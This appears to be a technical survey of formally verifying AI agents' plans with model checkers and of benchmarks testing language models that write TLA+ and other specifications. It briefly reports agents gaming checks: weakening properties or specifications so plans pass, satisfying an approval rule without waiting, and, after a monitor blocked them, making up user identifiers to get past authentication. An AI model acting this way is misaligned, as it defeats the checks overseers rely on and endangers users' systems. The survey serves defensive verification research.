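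The two methods did better on different kinds of problems. Of 283 specifications about graphs, ATR repaired 260 and GPT-4 repaired 158. Of 138 about résumés, GPT-4 repaired 119 and ATR repaired 38. Trying both would therefore repair more specifications than using either alone.

Newer language models have replaced all of those used in these experiments, so the error rates are probably out of date. Even with a better model, it would be hard to tell whether a repair is correct. Hasan and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if it gave the same results as a known correct specification, which an agent's new plan does not have. An agent told only to make the network check pass could weaken the property Private to cover only databases labeled as production, so the agent should be free to change the plan but not the properties.

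## Translating plain-language plans into checkable models: the JPMorgan experiment

Hong and colleagues asked language models for single Alloy formulas. A plan written in ordinary English needs a larger translation, because its steps have to become a formal model and its purpose a property. In October 2025, Ramani and colleagues at JPMorgan tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 could do this translation. They also asked both language models to judge the same plans without a model checker, and this was more accurate.

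### From English to NuSMV

The plans came from PlanBench, a benchmark for testing whether language models can plan. Each task describes a situation, a goal and a proposed plan. PlanBench also asks why a faulty plan fails, but Ramani and colleagues kept only the question of whether it is valid. They showed the language model one worked example and had it write a formal model for NuSMV in four parts:

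1. Each fact becomes a variable that is true or false.
2. The starting situation sets the variables' first values.
3. Each action becomes a rule that changes some variables, provided its preconditions hold.
4. A step counter called "stage" keeps the actions in order.

The goal becomes the LTL property F(goal), and NuSMV decides whether the formal model satisfies it.

Suppose a plan moves a shop's order database to a larger server in four steps: back up the old database, start the new server, restore the backup onto it, and switch the shop to the new server. The same method might produce this:

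```
MODULE main
VAR
  stage    : 0..4;
  backup   : boolean;   -- a backup exists
  new_up   : boolean;   -- the new server is running
  restored : boolean;   -- the new server has the data
  switched : boolean;   -- the shop uses the new server
ASSIGN
  init(stage)    := 0;
  init(backup)   := FALSE;
  init(new_up)   := FALSE;
  init(restored) := FALSE;
  init(switched) := FALSE;

  next(backup)   := stage = 0 ? TRUE : backup;
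  next(new_up)   := stage = 1 ? TRUE : new_up;
  next(restored) := (stage = 2 & backup & new_up) ? TRUE : restored;
  next(switched) := (stage = 3 & restored) ? TRUE : switched;
  next(stage)    := stage < 4 ? stage + 1 : 4;

LTLSPEC F (switched & restored)
```

Each "next" line gives a variable's value after the current step. At stage 2, "restored" becomes true if a backup exists and the new server is running. Otherwise it stays as it was. If the plan tried to restore the data before starting the server, neither the restore nor the switch would do anything, and NuSMV would reject the plan.

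F(goal) is a weak test, however, because the plan would still pass with a fifth step that deletes the new server. It would also pass if a step's preconditions failed, as long as the goal didn't depend on that step. On a live system, such a step might return an error and stop the script halfway. A stricter specification would require the goal to hold at the last stage and every step's preconditions to hold when it runs.

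### Direct judgment was more accurate

In the results below, precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that were accepted. The last column gives time as a multiple of what GPT-4o took to judge plans directly.

| Language model and method | Undecided | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 6.0 |
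| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% | 1.0 |

Plans whose translations contained a parsing error counted as undecided and are excluded from the accuracy figures. If these plans are counted as wrong answers, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV falls to about 89% and GPT-4o's to about 34%. Even on the plans it decided, GPT-4o with NuSMV did slightly worse than a program that called every plan valid, which would have scored about 56%.

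For infrastructure, accepting a faulty plan is usually worse than rejecting a sound one. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 plans:

| Language model and method | Faulty plans accepted | Sound plans rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 3 | 36 | 69 |
| GPT-5 alone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 115 | 199 | 346 |
| GPT-4o alone | 12 | 184 | 0 |

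Adding NuSMV to GPT-5 caused many more false alarms and undecided cases but let through hardly any more faulty plans. Adding it to GPT-4o let through almost ten times as many faulty plans, and the model checker had approved each one.

These figures are little evidence that the translations were faithful, because a wrong formal model can still give the right verdict. If GPT-5 left out the rule that restoring needs a backup, the database plan would pass, and the benchmark would record a correct answer. Ramani and colleagues did not count how many formal models passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a systematic review, describes another study in which the researchers corrected the formal models by hand before checking them.

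### One execution leaves little to search

The database model has 5 × 2⁴ = 80 possible states, but only five are reachable, one for each stage. Each state leads to exactly one next state, so NuSMV has only one path to check. Checking a fixed sequence of steps like this amounts to simulating it, so a short script that applied the four steps in order and looked at the result would reach the same verdict.

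A model checker is most useful for covering executions nobody thought of, and this experiment had none. GPT-5 judged plans directly with an error rate of only 0.41%, so NuSMV could improve very little, and translating the plans into models added a new source of errors.

The database plan has a serious fault that appears only when the formal model includes the shop's customers, who keep placing orders while the plan runs. If an order may or may not arrive just before each of the four steps, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible executions. The backup includes an order that arrives before the first step, but an order that arrives before any later step goes into the old database after the backup and never reaches the new server. Fourteen of the 16 executions therefore lose at least one order, though all 16 satisfy F(goal). The missing property is G(if the shop uses the new server, that server has every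 order). The plan would satisfy it if the shop closed before the backup.

Twenty such events would produce about a million executions. Exhaustive search is useful for plans with branches, failures or other programs running at the same time.

*RECEIPT* (2026) gives the example of an agent operating a program that may exit between any two steps. TLC explored every interleaving of four processes: a sender, an observer, the agent and the program. All seven properties held under the protocol's ordering rules, but five failed without them. Tests on real processes, without a language model, reproduced four of the orderings that the rules forbid.

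Language models also make more mistakes when they have to coordinate several agents. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote coordination protocols in PlusCal for 48 tasks, including running software release pipelines. Thirty of the protocols passed TLC's first check, but only four of the 16 for the hardest tasks did. The 18 that failed all passed after Claude used TLC's counterexamples to repair them one to four times.

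Most repairs dealt with deadlocks. In one common pattern, a coordinating agent stops after a set number of messages, but another agent has to retry a failed tool call and sends an extra message that no agent will receive. The largest formal model had 7.7 million states, and TLC finished every check in under a minute.

Xia and colleagues then compared verified and unverified protocols on 15 tasks. Agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs with verified protocols and 31.1% with unverified ones. Some agents with verified protocols still got stuck because they did not follow the order of steps that TLC had checked. The check did not cover liveness, since some legitimate loops can continue forever, such as one in which a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft.

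### Limits that depend on time and arithmetic

In *VerAct*, Nguyen (2026) found that performance fell by 41% when language models verified their own actions, and attributes the drop to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). VerAct instead has a language model propose actions and a symbolic checker decide whether they are allowed. In 28,080 episodes with four language models, it succeeded 80.1% of the time and never broke a constraint. Guardrails based on generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time.

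The difference from the JPMorgan result probably comes from the tasks. Judging a PlanBench plan requires tracking which facts are true after each action. VerAct's constraints include medication limits, financial thresholds and prerequisites for an operation, and checking a limit may require adding up amounts over a period. An infrastructure equivalent would be "restart at most three servers in any hour." If servers restarted at 9:05, 9:20 and 9:50, a fourth restart would break the rule at 10:00 but not at 10:10. A few lines of code can check this reliably, and an engineer has to write them only once. Ramani and colleagues' method requires a new formal model for every plan, and each translation could introduce an error.

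Errors also accumulate when a language model judges every action rather than each plan once, as it does for PlanBench. If 1% of its verdicts are wrong, about 40% of 50-action episodes contain at least one wrong verdict.

GPT-5's high score on PlanBench also doesn't mean that language models are good at planning in general. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on 50 tasks written in English, each based on a hidden formal model. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out the whole plan first, but only 40% when it acted step by step. The language models recognized unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time.

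Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also avoided having to translate English into formal models. They started with formal models, had GPT-5 describe them in English, and checked the descriptions by hand. A program could then test every action against the original formal model. A team that already has a formal model of its infrastructure could likewise describe the available actions to the agent in English and test its choices against the model.

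### Confirming the translation

If a language model does translate the plan or its properties, someone still has to check that the translation is right. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to the person asking for the plan. GPT-4 extracts rules from the request, translates them into LTL and then into the language of the model checker PRISM, and puts them back into English. The user confirms the rules that look right and sets a slider for how strictly each one applies. GPT-4 also writes the plan and translates it for the model checker, with up to three attempts to satisfy the rules.

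Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions on tasks such as cooking for a dinner party and escorting patients through a hospital. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for usefulness, satisfaction and the quality of its output, but not for ease of use. The study did not measure how many of the plans were correct. In the version that did not let users correct the rules, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules.

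However, a user who approves the English version of a rule has not checked the formula. Lee and colleagues' own templates contain formulas that don't match their descriptions:

- **"The meatballs cannot be cooked until the ingredients are mixed"** becomes G(¬brown U mix). The operator U, "until," means that nobody browns the meatballs until mixing happens, and that mixing does happen. But G requires this to be true again at every later moment, including while the meatballs are browning. If "mix" is true only during mixing, the formula rejects a plan that mixes first and browns afterward. Removing G fixes it.
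- **"There is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6:00 PM"** becomes a formula that, even on a generous reading, requires only a party at some time from then on. A party on Thursday would satisfy it. In the same form, a rule requiring a backup at 2 AM would accept one taken a week late.

The sliders would also be risky for infrastructure. VeriPlan samples the rules it checks, and a lower setting makes a rule less likely to be included. That may be acceptable when planning a dinner party, but an engineer would want a rule against deleting production databases included in every check.

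*As You Wish* (2026), a paper on farm robots, leaves less of the translation to a language model. A conventional program converts the robot's plan from XML, a structured text format, into Promela for Spin. A language model writes only the LTL formula, and the tool Spot generates example executions from it. An arbiter must accept these examples before Spin checks the plan. An example with the dinner party on Thursday would reveal the mistake in VeriPlan's formula to someone who cannot read LTL.

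*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses LTL without a model checker. (Danil Grigorev is not the engineer from DataTalks.Club.) The system translates a household task into LTL, then asks a language model to review each action with those around it and to move, remove or add actions. It never tests the plan against the formula. The paper's formula for making tea, F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve), would also be of little use in model checking, because it requires all three actions but doesn't specify their order.

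With Claude as the reviewer, the full system produced plans with an average of 9.47 ordering errors. The average rose to 9.80 when the researchers removed LTL and to 16.48 when they removed the review, which matches the average for the original plans written by a very small language model. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from Claude's review, so the experiment is not evidence for formal checking. The error count is also crude because it compares plans position by position, so one missing action near the start can make every later action count as an error.

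### Longer plans

None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed demonstrated model checking on realistic long tasks, such as the software repairs in the SWE-bench benchmark, which may take hundreds of actions. The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. This finding comes from a small literature, since Dantas and colleagues classify only four of the 38 studies, including Ramani's and VeriPlan, as model checking. Their first search also missed ten relevant studies, which they found when they repeated it.

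Dantas and colleagues attribute the gap to state explosion, but a plan's length alone does not cause state explosion. A fixed plan of 300 steps passes through only 301 states, and AgentProof, one of the tools in the review, checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Another likely reason for the gap is that an agent repairing software often has no complete plan to check.

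The review also covers a study of what agents handling customer transactions do after a check stops them. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Dantas and colleagues call the loss in task completion the "verifier tax". They give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of two open-weight language models.

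Another system in the review, Agent-C, avoided this loss by having the language model generate a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. GPT-5's rule compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task-completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The way a system handles violations may therefore matter as much as how reliably it detects them.

Newer work has not yet demonstrated exhaustive checking of long plans. *GAVEL* (2026) handles long household tasks, but it simulates each plan on a graph of objects and their locations. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks plans with branches and loops, but its examples are short. Its agent writes each plan in a restricted form of Python, which conventional code turns into a formal model for nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV. As with Soteria, no language model has to translate the steps from English.

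The formal model lets a loop repeat any number of times, so the check covers loops of unknown length. This can also cause false alarms, because without a fairness assumption, the property "the plan eventually ends" fails even for a sensible plan with a loop.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the system on a plan for dealing with a hacked computer, which includes opening a ticket, requesting approval and isolating the machine from the network. They made seven faulty versions, each breaking a different rule, and nuXmv caught all seven. Two were liveness failures: one plan never isolated the computer, and another never resolved or escalated its ticket. The system can therefore detect these faults before any tool runs, but the original plan has only eight calls in a straight line, so simulation could have found the faults too.

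The system sends counterexamples back to the language model, which tries to repair the plan. This is more useful than a bare rejection, but the repair can only be as good as the rule it is checked against. The rule described as "human approval before strong action" requires only that the plan has requested approval. Unless the approval tool waits for an answer, an agent could satisfy the rule by sending the request and immediately isolating the computer.

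## Language models writing TLA+: what three benchmarks measured

Ramani and colleagues counted a verdict as correct even if the formal model behind it was wrong. Three recent benchmarks test the TLA+ that language models write. Two start from English, and the third from the source code of a working system.

### The Loyola study: 30 language models, 26 test specifications

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) collected 205 specifications from a public library of examples and used 26 of them to test 30 language models. The models had to recreate each specification mainly from its English comments. Each result had to parse as syntactically valid TLA+ and then pass TLC.

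The study's headline figures of 26.6% for parsing and 8.6% for TLC are averages over 25 open-weight language models. Some of these models are tiny, and individual models did much better than the averages.

| Language model | Prompt | Parsed | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 open-weight models | Three worked examples | 26.6% | 0% |
| Average of 25 open-weight models | Examples, plus instructions for each part | 24.9% | 8.6% |
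| DeepSeek R1 8B | Examples, plus instructions for each part | 57.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 | Three worked examples | 100% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Three worked examples | 92.3% | 11.5% |

The 0% in the first row is weak evidence about the language models, because in almost all of those runs TLC could not find a file it needed or clashed with another run over a working directory. The counts behind the second row are also inconsistent, since the 122 TLC failures and 56 passes add up to 178, but only 162 specifications had parsed and could go on to TLC.

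Many syntax errors involved notation from other languages, such as semicolons from C and Java, or the symbol ∧ where the parser expects `/\`. These errors can't cause a false pass, and a simple program could correct many of them. All the language models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

### TLA+-Bench: one set of outputs, several scores

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same group, gathers 403 specifications that pass TLC into a larger benchmark. Each comes with a TLC configuration file that names the properties to check and the formula that describes the system's behavior, and sets values for any constants.

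Six language models each attempted 100 of the specifications, once per specification. For each one, the model received an English description written by GPT-5. Its answer counted as correct if it parsed and TLC, run with the original configuration file, found no violation.

| Language model | Parsed | Correct | Correct when told the expected names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 26% |
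| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 29% | 1% | 4% |

The group ran these tests in June and July 2026, but the three strongest language models it tested date from 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher.

Mismatched names between the specification and its configuration file account for 64% of the three strongest language models' failures. For example, one language model specified the behavior of a 12-hour clock correctly, but TLC could not run the specification because it called the main formula "Spec" where the configuration file expected "HC," and it added a constant that the file did not define. These mismatches matter less for checking plans, because the same program can write both files or supply the names. The last column is therefore more relevant, and even there the best result is 26%.

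Without the names, the three strongest language models were correct on 25% of the basic specifications but only 2% of the harder ones.

The three language models produced 300 specifications, of which 30 were correct, but 18 of those 30 tested almost nothing. Nine never left their starting state, and the other nine checked only a type invariant, which requires each variable to hold the right kind of value.

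| Grading rule | Correct, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| The prompt includes the expected names (a separate set of outputs) | 18.7% |
| Default | 10.0% |
| The specification must also leave its starting state and check more than types | 4.0% |
| The default, plus a test that replaces each invariant with TRUE | 1.7% |

Bisharat and colleagues emphasize the elevenfold range from 18.7% to 1.7%, but the 1.7% figure is doubtful. Their test counts a pass as meaningful if TLC reports a failure after TRUE replaces the invariant. TRUE holds in every state, so a specification that satisfied the original invariant should pass again. It could fail if the specification also uses the same formula for something else. In the original clock specification, one formula is both the invariant and the starting condition, so replacing it would leave the clock without a starting hour. Without this test, the range is less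 than fivefold, which is still enough to change a reader's conclusion.

### SysMoBench: formal models of real code

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, set a task closer to modeling live infrastructure. A language model receives the source code of a system and a list of the actions to include, and writes a formal model. The eleven systems range from a 213-line lock in an operating system to etcd, a database that Kubernetes uses to store its records, and ZooKeeper, which helps servers coordinate. Evaluation has four phases:

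1. Syntax: does the formal model parse?
2. Runtime: can TLC run it without errors, and do its actions actually occur?
3. Conformance: does it allow the steps recorded in logs of the real system?
4. Invariants: does it satisfy properties that experts wrote for the system? Despite the name, these include liveness properties.

The third phase uses trace validation. In the benchmark's current version, TLC receives one logged step at a time (the state before, the action and the state after), so the result shows exactly which action is wrong. In the fourth phase, a language model rewrites the experts' properties to use the formal model's variable names, which avoids the naming problem in TLA+-Bench.

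The first results covered four language models from mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% in every phase on the small lock. On etcd's 2,159 lines of code, its formal model reproduced only 7.7% of the logged actions but satisfied 69.2% of the properties. The property score is less impressive than it looks, because a formal model that does very little satisfies most safety properties. A formal model that allowed every conceivable step would reproduce every logged action but satisfy few properties, so the two scores need to be read together.

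Across the benchmark, the formal models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. One important cause was missing or incorrect fairness assumptions, which usually lead to false alarms when someone checks a plan.

In May 2026, the team described newer results in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers. The latest leading language models had near-perfect syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. On invariants, the weakest model scored 16% and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%. A data file for the SysMoBench leaderboard has higher scores, including 85.8% conformance for Claude Opus 4.7, but the benchmark's developers marked the numbers as placeholders.

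The team attributes the low scores to "textbook modeling." When they asked Claude for a specification of etcd, it produced one for Raft, the protocol that etcd implements, much as it appears in the original Raft paper. A Claude Sonnet formal model of how ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader shows the two kinds of error that result:

- **States that the real system never enters.** A ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from each other server. The formal model kept the old votes as well, so a server that changed its vote had two.
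- **Real states that the formal model never reaches.** When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it updates its own round number and then processes the message. The formal model did not let a server process such a message at all, although this happens in every election.

### How these errors mislead a check

Suppose a plan upgrades three servers in turn, taking each one down briefly. Before each upgrade, it waits until a monitoring service lists all three as healthy. At most one server should be down at any time, and the plan should eventually end.

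If the formal model keeps old health reports, as Claude's kept old votes, a server that is down is still reported as healthy. The plan can then move on too early, and the model checker finds a state with two servers down. This is a false alarm if the real service replaces a server's report as soon as the server goes down. The same error can also cause a false pass. If an upgraded server never comes back, the real plan waits forever, but the old report lets the plan finish in the formal model.

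A formal model with missing states can also pass an unsafe plan or raise a false alarm about a sound one. The real service may take a few seconds to notice that a server is down, and in that time the plan can read an outdated server list and take down a second server. If the formal model updates the list in the same step that takes the first server down, the list is never outdated in the model, and the unsafe plan passes. ChatGPT's translation of the DynamoDB race hid the bug in the same way. A false alarm occurs if the formal model ignores reports from upgraded servers, much as Claude's formal model rejected messages from later rounds. The first upgraded server then never counts as healthy, and a sound plan appears to be stuck.

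### Why the scores are not comparable

GPT-5's output passed the TLC model checker on 26.9% of the Loyola study's test specifications but only 4% of TLA+-Bench's, although the groups that ran the two tests overlapped. The Loyola prompt included three worked examples, but the TLA+-Bench prompt had none. TLA+-Bench also left out 46 specifications with only one reachable state, because any language model would pass them. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but nobody has tested their effects separately.

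SysMoBench differs even more:

| | Loyola study | TLA+-Bench | SysMoBench, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Comments from the original | Description by GPT-5 | Source code and a list of actions |
| Test tasks | 26 | 100 | 11 |
| Attempts | One | One | Best of five, with up to three rounds of repairs |
| Who wrote the properties | The language model | The language model | Experts |
| What the score counts | Whole specifications | Whole specifications | Actions or properties |

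An average conformance of 46% does not mean that 46% of the formal models were right. A formal model that reproduces half of a system's actions may be no use for a plan that depends on the other half. In SysMoBench's overall score, syntax and runtime each count for 15%, according to the benchmark's code repository, sys-intelligence's *SysMoBench*, so a formal model can earn 30% without matching the real system at all.

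### Specula: a tool that tests its own specifications

The scores in the May 2026 article are for language models without specialized tools. *Specula*, which works through coding agents such as Claude Code, gets full conformance and invariant scores on SysMoBench's current tasks, according to SIGOPS. Specula's documentation says the agent alternates between comparing its formal model with logs and running the model checker. When the checker finds a counterexample, the agent decides whether the fault lies in the code or the formal model, and writes a test to trigger any suspected bug in the real system.

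In one comparison, Specula found 62 bugs, while a plain coding agent found two. An agent that also had TLA+'s syntax checker and model checker found three, so access to the tools made little difference by itself. Specula also compares its formal models with the code, corrects the models, and checks more invariants.

A full conformance score covers only what the logs contain. In one SysMoBench run, the logs of a lock never included one of its actions, so there was nothing to compare with that part of the formal model.

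Specula would be most useful for the reusable part of a specification, such as how a load balancer behaves. It needs source code and logs, which cloud providers have for their own services but customers often do not. A new plan has no logs because it has never run, so a team needs another way to check that the plan's steps were translated correctly.

### When one language model writes everything

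If an agent writes a plan, a formal model and the properties to check, one misunderstanding can affect all three. The plan to move a shop's database to a new server, for example, loses any order that arrives after the backup. An agent that forgot about customers when writing the plan would probably leave them out of the formal model too, and would have no reason to write a property about their orders. If the agent then ran the model checker and reported that the plan passed, the result would show only that its plan, formal model and properties agree with one another.

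The model checker cannot detect this. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a paper on translating English into logic, points out that a logic solver can likewise return the expected answer even when the translation is wrong.

An agent that has to pass the check may also weaken the specification. Computer Things describes an agent that wrote TLA+ and suggested a change whenever the model checker found a bug. If the cause was a race condition, it often proposed a specification that allowed race conditions.

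Such checks can still find errors. Claude wrote all 48 coordination protocols in the TraceFix experiment, and TLC found errors in 18 of them. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a tool that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 logs from a small etcd program but no properties. Claude wrote a specification and its own safety invariant, and the model checker returned a counterexample that matched an unfixed etcd bug. The bug had been reported in April 2026, after Claude's training data ended. This one success shows that a language model can write a property that exposes a real bug, but not how often the method works.

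A counterexample is therefore worth investigating no matter who wrote the specification. A pass is much weaker evidence because it depends on what the language model left out.

### Separate authors and real logs

People could write the properties instead, as SysMoBench's developers did. Cheng and colleagues report that adding etcd to the benchmark took four days and that recording logs is most of the work for a new system, so writing the properties is a small part of it. An engineer who knows the shop might require that the database in use always contain every order. But if no orders arrive in the formal model after the backup, the faulty plan still satisfies this property. Checking a statement that should fail, such as "no order arrives after the backup," would expose the omission, and a similar check would have exposed ChatGPT's merged steps.

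A second language model could write the formal model without seeing the first one's work, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. In TLA+-Bench, the three strongest language models all failed in the same way on 30 of the 100 specifications. If their failures had been unrelated, the same totals would have produced about 19 such cases. Hard specifications probably explain some of the overlap, and 29 of the 30 cases involved names or other configuration details. The result is therefore weak evidence of shared misunderstandings, but it suggests that using separate language models is not enough to make their errors independent.

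Trace validation compares the formal model with logged events, which no language model made up. The shop's logs would show orders arriving all day, so a formal model without customers would fail the comparison unless someone had removed those events from the logs. The comparison may still involve a language model. SysMoBench, for example, now uses a coding agent to help with it.

### Plans that the check must reject

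Another reply is to break a plan on purpose, leave the property unchanged, and see whether the check rejects the plan. This is more informative than TLA+-Bench's test, which changed the property instead.

The corrected server replacement plan has three steps. Dropping any one step or swapping two neighboring steps gives five broken plans, and each violates at least one of the two properties. If an agent had written a weaker liveness property that required only that the step counter reach 3, a plan that never deletes the old server would pass, which would show that the property is too weak.

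A program can make these changes, so the agent does not have to think of them. Some changes are harmless, such as starting the shop's new server before backing up the old database, so a person has to look at any changed plan that passes.

Automatically dropping and swapping steps cannot expose anything the formal model leaves out, such as the customers. Engineers can also test the model with plans that caused past incidents, such as a migration that lost orders. If the model cannot represent the lost orders, it is missing something important.

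### Agreement between translations

The last reply is to translate the same text several times and accept the result only if the translations agree. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, tested this on an AWS service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's policies, such as an airline's refund rules. It works as follows:

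1. A language model turns the policy into logical rules, which people can then correct.
2. Three language models separately translate the chatbot's answer into the vocabulary of those rules.
3. A solver compares the meaning of the translations, so differences in wording don't matter.
4. If all three agree, the solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules.

Each of the 563 test answers was run three times with uncorrected rules, giving 1,689 decisions. The last row shows a language model that judged the answers directly.

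| Method | Valid answers accepted, of 1,131 | Other answers accepted, of 558 | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 7.8% |
| Two of three translations agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) | 6.8% |
| All three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 7.3% |

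An and colleagues emphasize that soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, rose from 98.4% with one translation to 99.4% with three. A system that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure. Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. If the results were similar for infrastructure plans, engineers would have to review about 85% of the plans that should be approved themselves.

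In a small case study of an airline's refund policy, correcting the rules by hand reduced wrong approvals from two to none across 62 test statements and raised the number of valid statements accepted from 11 to 20 out of 44. The corrections took several hours, and the people making them had already seen about two-thirds of the tests.

Agreement among the three translations cannot reveal a mistake in the rules, because all three rely on them. Similarly, if three translations of a plan used the same formal model of the infrastructure, they would share any error in it, and all three might leave out the customers.

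Whole formal models are also harder to compare than single statements. The system built by An and colleagues gives its translators a fixed vocabulary, but language models writing TLA+ often choose their own names. An engineer could set the variable names in advance, then look for a sequence of steps that one formal model allows and another forbids.

Disagreement between translations can be useful because it may mean the English is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses repeated translations to find ambiguous requirements for medical devices, though it does not yet handle properties over time.

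*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes another way to compare translations. The method translates a statement into logic, translates the logic back into English and then into logic again, and tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. This can expose a mistake in the later steps, but it may miss an omission in the first one. If the first translation of the shop's plan left out the customers, the new English version would leave them out too, and the two logical versions would still be equivalent.

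## Soteria: an agent that must write its plan in a checkable language

Soteria makes the agent write its plan in a small formal language, so the verifier can check the plan as written. This avoids the translation step that caused errors in the JPMorgan experiment. The rules that plans must obey still need translating, but people can check that translation once and reuse it for many plans.

Mike He and colleagues, of Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, describe the design in *Soteria*. They tested it with four language models on 207 tasks involving customer service, files, documents and the command line, not live infrastructure.

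### A plan as a graph

A Soteria plan is a graph. Its nodes are states, which are stages of the work, and its arrows are transitions between them. Each transition makes at most one tool call and can have a guard, a condition on the results so far that must be true before the agent can take that transition. A plan ends in an accepting state if the task is complete, or in a halting state if the agent cannot safely continue.

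The paper's main example is a request to cancel an airline reservation. The airline allows this within 24 hours of booking, but the agent must first confirm that the customer has not already flown any of the flights. A faulty plan looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if it is 24 hours or less, without checking for flown flights. The cancellation tool would not prevent the mistake, because it cancels any reservation it receives.

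The same fault could occur in a plan to delete a database. The following illustration is not from the paper. Suppose a company lets agents delete databases that nobody has queried for 30 days, provided that a backup exists somewhere the deletion cannot reach. An agent writes this plan:

```
def Delete_Unused(name: str):

  @state
  def LOOKUP():
    days = call(Days-Since-Last-Query, name)
    goto(DECIDE)

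  @state
  def DECIDE():
    if days >= 30:
      goto(DELETE)
    else:
      goto(NOT_PERMITTED)

  @state
  def DELETE():
    result = call(Delete-Database, name)
    goto(DONE)

  accepting(DONE)
  halting(NOT_PERMITTED)
```

The plan omits the backup check. In Soteria's notation, the company's rule would be:

∀ d : Delete-Database. ∃ b : Check-Backup. b ≺ d ∧ b.name = d.name ∧ b.result = true

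In words, every call d that deletes a database must come after a call b that checked for a backup of the same database and found one. The symbol ≺ means "happened before." The airline's rule about flown flights has the same form.

### Three checks before the first tool call

Soteria turns the plan and the rules into statements for Dafny to prove. For each state s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have at that point. In the DELETE state, for example, Σ(s) includes days ≥ 30, because the plan can reach DELETE only through that guard. The formula also includes what each tool's contract guarantees about the tool's result.

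Dafny then has to prove three things:

- **Every tool call meets its precondition:** Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v). Whenever the plan is in state s and guard g is true, the arguments v satisfy the tool's precondition P.
- **Some guard is always open:** Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. At least one of the guards leading out of the state is true. If the agent had written "days > 30" and "days < 30," a database last queried exactly 30 days ago would leave the plan stuck. Soteria also rejects a plan with a state that no execution can reach.
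- **Every path obeys the rules.** The verifier keeps a log of the calls along each path, with their order, arguments and results. Every rule must hold for the log at every state where the plan can end.

The deletion plan passes the guard check but fails the last one, because the path to DONE contains a deletion and no backup check. Adding the missing call is not always enough:

| Version of the plan | Result |
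|---|---|
| No backup check | Rejected |
| Checks for a backup, then deletes the database whatever the answer | Rejected, because the answer may be false |
| Checks for a backup of another database | Rejected, because the names may differ |
| Checks for a backup of the same database and deletes it only if there is one | Accepted |

Soteria can also track where a value came from. One of its example rules requires a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup, so the language model cannot make it up. A similar rule for infrastructure could require the ID of any storage volume an agent deletes to come from a list of staging volumes. The PocketOS agent only guessed that its deletion would affect staging.

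Even the accepted plan could destroy the only copy of the data, because Soteria covers every branch of one plan but does not model other programs running at the same time. Σ(s) describes the plan's variables, not the cloud, so once the backup check returns "true," that result stays true for the rest of the proof. If a cleanup job deletes the backup a minute later, the plan still deletes the database. DynamoDB's delayed Enactor relied on an outdated check in the same way.

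The three checks do not require the plan to do what the user asked, either. A plan that goes straight to NOT_PERMITTED makes no tool calls, so it breaks no rules.

### Dead ends and loops

The guard check rules out dead ends but not endless loops, such as polling a server that never comes up. Soteria prevents these loops by rejecting any plan whose graph contains a cycle. If every tool call returns, an accepted plan with n states ends after at most n − 1 transitions. Every accepted plan then satisfies the liveness property "the plan eventually ends", without Soteria having to prove that any particular loop ends.

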